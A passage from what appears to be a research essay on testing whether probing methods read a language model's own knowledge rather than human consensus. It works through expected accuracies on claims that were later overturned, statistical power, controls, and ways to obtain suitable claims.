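Suppose every method reads the feature it tracks with 90% reliability. Where the model has no evidence against the consensus, its best guess is presumably the consensus. If it has good evidence on 70% of the overturned claims, a method that tracks its knowledge should get 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them right:

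| What the method tracks | Confirmed claims | Overturned claims | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's knowledge, with evidence on 70% of reversals | 90% | 66% | 78% |
| The model's knowledge, with evidence on 30% of reversals | 90% | 34% | 62% |
| The consensus when training ended | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| The model's direct answer | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| The dissenters' view | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| An unrelated feature | 50% | 50% | 50% |

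The last column matters most. On a test with only overturned claims, a probe for dissenting opinion would score higher than one for the model's knowledge. A good method would also look bad, because it can reflect real knowledge and still score 34%, which is below chance. On the full set, every rival in the table scores 50%, no matter how reliably it detects its feature. Only a method with some information about which consensus was mistaken can score higher.

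A probe for human belief might score slightly more than 50% if the overturned views had weaker support to begin with, because it would follow them less consistently and so make fewer errors on them. Matching the claims should limit this, but researchers should also measure the scores they can get from the wording alone, from random probes and from surveys of how strongly experts agreed. A convincing result would beat the best of these baselines by at least 10 points. With 400 independent claims, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 3.5 points if their errors are unrelated, so 10 points is nearly three standard errors. With 100 claims, an equally convincing lead would be about 20 points, which is realistic only if the model has evidence on most of the reversals.

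The claims have to be independent. If one discovery overturned four related claims, a method will probably get all four right or all four wrong, so 400 such claims provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key matter less. If later evidence is misleading on 10% of the claims, a method that should score 78% would score about 72%, and the rivals would stay at 50%.

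As with reworded questions, the test also needs a supervised probe as a control, here trained on half of the claim pairs and tested on the rest. If that probe also scored 50%, the test would be inconclusive, because the model might lack the evidence or 200 labels might be too few to train a probe to detect it.

Finding the claims would be the hardest part, because experts probably don't abandon 200 confident and unrelated views in the year or two after a model's training ends. Researchers could train a model only on text written before an earlier date, which would give them decades of reversals, but this would be expensive and the model would have less evidence to draw on. They could also train a model on documents about an invented setting where every character believes one thing but scattered measurements imply another. This guarantees that the evidence is there and that nobody outside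 the experiment has an opinion. But as with the quirky models, knowledge that researchers plant may be easier to find than knowledge a model has picked up by itself.

Even a clear pass would leave open one other explanation, that the method reports what people would conclude after seeing enough evidence rather than what is true. Those conclusions match the answer key on every item, because a claim enters the set only once people have changed their minds about it. They would differ from the truth only where more evidence would still mislead people, such as footage from a hacked camera, and no answer key that people write can include those cases.
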